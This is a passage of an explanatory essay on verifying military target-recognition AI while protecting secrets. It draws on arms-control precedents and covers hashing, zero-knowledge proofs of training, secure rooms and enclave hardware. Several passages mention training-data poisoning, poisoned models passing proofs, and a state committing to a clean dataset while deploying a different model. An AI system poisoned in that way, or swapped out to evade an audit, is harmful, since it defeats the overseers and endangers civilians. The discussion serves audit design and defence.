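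The published accuracy figures don't fill the gap. The Ukrainian ministry says its own system detects 70% of enemy targets, but doesn't give a false-alarm rate alongside that figure. The head of a company that trained a model on the platform claimed that fewer than 5% of signals were false, according to Fakti.bg. If he meant that 5% of alerts were wrong, the model is good. If he meant that it flags 5% of harmless objects, and it also detects 70% of targets, then on roads where 1% of vehicles are military, only about 12% of its alerts would be right. An ally would learn more by asking which he meant than by getting another million frames.

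Shared data can also be used for purposes very different from the original one. One of the first British pilot projects uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to protect a defence site, and the government lists protesters among the people the system should detect. Listing the permitted uses and requiring new ones to be reported would let Ukraine and British legislators see such changes.

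### Exchanging test standards

Rivals could exchange their testing rules and keep their data secret, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose. The air force might tell its neighbour that it approves a recogniser for a given condition only after testing it on at least 1,000 new images from that condition and finding that it flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. The neighbour would learn how careful the air force claims to be, but not which conditions it has approved recognisers for, and it couldn't confirm that the air force follows the rule.

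Exchanging test standards might still be useful even if neither side can confirm that the other runs the tests. Officers may copy a better test from the other side, since both armies need reliable systems, and each side's own auditors can apply an agreed list of tests. Lamberth and Scharre note that agreements without legal force have sometimes held, and that fear of a rival responding in kind restrains states more than a treaty's legal status does. That fear helps little here, because a state can't respond to a rival skipping tests if it doesn't know about it.

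The neighbour could also give the air force images of its own ambulances, school buses and pipe lorries, to help train the recogniser not to identify them as targets. Anyone could take these pictures from a roadside, so sharing them would reveal little. The air force would have to check the images for poisoning, because the neighbour could include a military lorry labelled as an ambulance.

### What rivals have shown each other before

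#### Missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. Each superpower listened to the other's signals during the Cold War. Under START I, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, the United States and Russia agreed to send most of these signals unencrypted. They also gave each other recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

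The treaty limited the total weight that each side's missiles could carry. For a given thrust, a heavier missile accelerates more slowly, so an analyst could use the measurements to estimate its payload and check that estimate against the declared figure. Each side gave the tapes to the other government, not to the public, and they did not reveal how a warhead was built.

The telemetry exchange worked partly because each side could check it independently. Radar and satellites tracked each launch, so a false tape would have contradicted their record of the flight. An antenna could also detect encryption by picking up a scrambled signal. New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, no longer limited payload weight, so the data had lost its main purpose. Russia was developing more new missiles than the United States and considered the exchange one-sided. The two countries agreed to share data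 on up to five launches a year each, with the testing side choosing which. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States stopped providing telemetry that June, and New START expired in February 2026.

A rival can watch a missile launch, but training data offers no comparable event to observe. If the air force withheld 10,000 images from an exchange, the neighbour would not notice the gap and would have no independent measurements to check the rest against. The recogniser also changes every month, while a missile's design lasts for years. Disclosing the share of snow images would also reveal much more than disclosing a missile's payload.

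#### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member ask for a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state. The host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention's Verification Annex calls this managed access, and allows the host to:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
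- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists;
- ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

No member requested one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and retaliation if it offends the host. Routine inspections of declared sites worked much better, and by July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But routine inspections could not guarantee that declarations were honest. International investigators concluded that Syria's forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention in 2013.

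Random selection and narrow questions would both suit training data. An inspector could pick 10 of the recogniser's 200 image folders at random, leave the rest closed, and use software to answer a single question about the 10. Choosing the question is difficult. Chemical inspectors look for substances on an agreed list, but no government has agreed to a list of forbidden training images, and inspectors can't test for a missing snow picture the way they test a sample for a chemical.

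#### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq had built up a large arsenal and invaded Kuwait. Governments voluntarily report how many weapons they imported and exported each year in seven categories, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. They can also report the weapons they already hold and those they buy from domestic producers, but they don't have to describe how well any of the weapons work.

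Because buyers and sellers both report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a mismatch can expose an omission. More than 100 states a year took part in the early 2000s, with a peak of about 120, but by the late 2010s fewer than a third of UN members did. States with nothing to declare saw little reason to file, there was no penalty for not reporting, and the Arms Trade Treaty gave many of them a second, similar form to complete. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007.

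A register of military datasets would be easy to set up, since an entry such as "we have trained a vehicle recogniser on labelled aerial images" gives a rival almost no useful information. But when an air force builds its own dataset, there is no seller whose report could be checked against its entry. Participation would also probably decline unless governments used the entries.

### Fingerprints and proofs

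Cryptography could replace some of the trust that these precedents needed. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one pixel changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the picture. The air force would compute a hash for each of its 100,000 images and labels, then combine the codes in pairs and repeat. After 17 rounds it would have a single code for the whole collection, which it could publish. To stop a rival from checking whether a picture it already owns is in the set, the air force would add a secret random number to each file before hashing it. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes the general tool, called a commitment, which ties its maker to particular data while keeping the data hidden.

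If the drone later hit a pipe lorry after its recogniser misidentified the vehicle, an investigator could ask for the training image behind the mistake. The air force would hand over that image and its label with the 17 neighbouring codes, which total about 544 bytes, and the investigator could recompute the published code. A match would show that the image and label were in the collection when the code was published. Computing the codes might take an hour on an ordinary computer. But the codes can't show that the label was right, or that engineers trained the drone's software on this collection and not another.

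A zero-knowledge proof of training addresses that last gap by letting a developer convince a checker that a model came from the committed data, without revealing the data or the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each training step was carried out correctly from proofs of a single property of the training or its result, which take less computation. The table gives the reported computing requirements. The tests used different models and computers, so the figures show only the rough scale.

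| Source | What the proof certifies | Time to make it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) | Training of a small model on handwritten digits (an earlier system, VeriML) | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 to run the computation | 1.2 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | Each step in adapting a language model, and where the data came from | 17 to 31 seconds a step | 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
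| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | The result of training a language model | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| *ZKPROV* (2025) | That an answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset | 0.8 seconds for one dataset | Under 1 second |

Step-by-step proofs remain slow. At 17 seconds a step, one machine would take about 47 hours to prove 10,000 steps in turn, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reached even that speed by changing only a small part added to the model. An air force that adapted a model each month could tolerate a two-day delay. Proving the full training of a large model would take far more computation.

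*zkLLMPoT* proves a single evaluation of the finished model, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of training. For the same reason, it can't show what happened during training, so a poisoned model could pass.

Another design, ZkAudit, fits military auditing better. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the developer first commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request any calculation on the hidden data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. A legislator's auditor might ask whether the data include at least 5,000 training images for every condition in which the air force has approved the recogniser, and get a yes or no.

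Even when cryptography keeps the images hidden, answers to questions about them leak information. Someone who could ask "are more than half of the images of snow?", then "more than a quarter?", halving the range each time, would need only seven questions to find the share of snow images to within one percentage point. The air force would therefore have to limit who asks and how often. If a neighbouring country asked whether the recogniser scores at least 90% on snow, a proved "no" would reveal the weakness, and a refusal would hint at it. Cryptography therefore eases the trade-off between transparency and security only for questions whose answers are harmless.

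The other limit is that the committed data may not be genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that a provider can't forge or replace the committed dataset, and doesn't analyze such attacks. Between rivals, this kind of attack is the most obvious one. The air force could assemble a clean dataset to show its rival, train a model on it, produce a valid proof, and fly a different model. An auditor inside the state can visit the base and compare the committed files with the original flight recordings and the software on the drones. A rival would need the same access, which the proof was meant to avoid.

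Proofs can also protect people whose records an army has used. One kind shows that the developer limited each record's influence on the model and added random noise during training, which makes it hard to recover any one person's data from the model. This does not protect people from being wrongly marked as militants, because training can keep every record private and still use bad labels.

### Secure rooms and secure hardware

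An auditor can view the images in a secure room without taking them away. The air force provides a computer with no outside connection, searches the auditor's notes and logs every query. This is the easiest way to find wrong labels, since the auditor can look at the lorries. It depends on the auditor's honesty and memory, and on the air force loading the real collection, which the auditor can check using the published code.

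Ukraine's sealed platform shows that restricted computing can work with millions of frames, but it is used to train models, not audit them. A version for auditors would need to show labels and samples, which a version for developers can hide.

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to read, and issue a signed statement of which program ran. An ally could send its own test program to the air force's computer, and the statement would show that nobody had altered it. This usually takes much less extra computing than zero-knowledge proofs, because the chip performs the ordinary calculation. But in 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection on current processors with equipment costing under $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail. The air force would have physical access to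 its own server, so a suspicious neighbour would have good reason to reject the signed statement. The method is more useful among allies, who mainly worry about accidents and leaks.

### The recogniser, field by field

The air force can combine these methods by giving each part of the record its own audience. The table shows one such policy.

| Field | Public, rivals included | Allies who fly the drones | Cleared auditors and lawyers |
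|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain mix | The rule that drones attack only in tested conditions | Exact shares and test results by condition | The same, with the files behind them |
| Label process | Written definitions of each label | Definitions and how often labellers disagreed | The same, with the contractor's name and instructions |
| Sensor type | "Daylight and infrared cameras" | Camera models and viewing angles | The same, with calibration records |
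| Locations | "Our own drones" | Climate and broad region | Coordinates and dates, in a secure room |
| Images | A code for each version | None, but they can run their own test images | All of them, in a secure room |

The terrain mix is the hardest field to disclose, because the same entry would help both a pilot and an enemy tank crew. The public rule must therefore leave out the list of approved conditions, since a list without snow would reveal as much as the 2% figure for snow. Publishing the old terrain shares after a fix would let outsiders see whether the air force catches its own faults.

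Label definitions can be disclosed most widely, including to the public. A definition such as "A lorry counts as military only if it carries a weapon" shows the public whom the air force intends to hit but gives a rival little help in hiding a tank. Publishing the definitions matters most for software that scores people, where they set out who counts as a fighter. Only the auditors see the contractor's name, which keeps it from anyone trying to poison the data.

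A rival that recovers a crashed drone will learn the sensor type anyway, so hiding the general description gains little. Allies need the exact sensor models and angles to avoid a mismatch like the one in the US Air Force experiment. Locations need the most protection, and the fewest readers have a legitimate need for them. A lawyer deciding whether the recogniser may be used in the north needs to know the climate, not which mountain road the drones were watching, and an auditor needs the coordinates only to investigate a suspicious group of pictures.

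Legislators in closed session would receive the allies' column, the auditors' findings, and a count of how often commanders had asked to use the recogniser outside its tested conditions. After a wrongful strike, an investigator independent of the command would get the sealed copy of the version in use that day and check it against the code the air force had already published.
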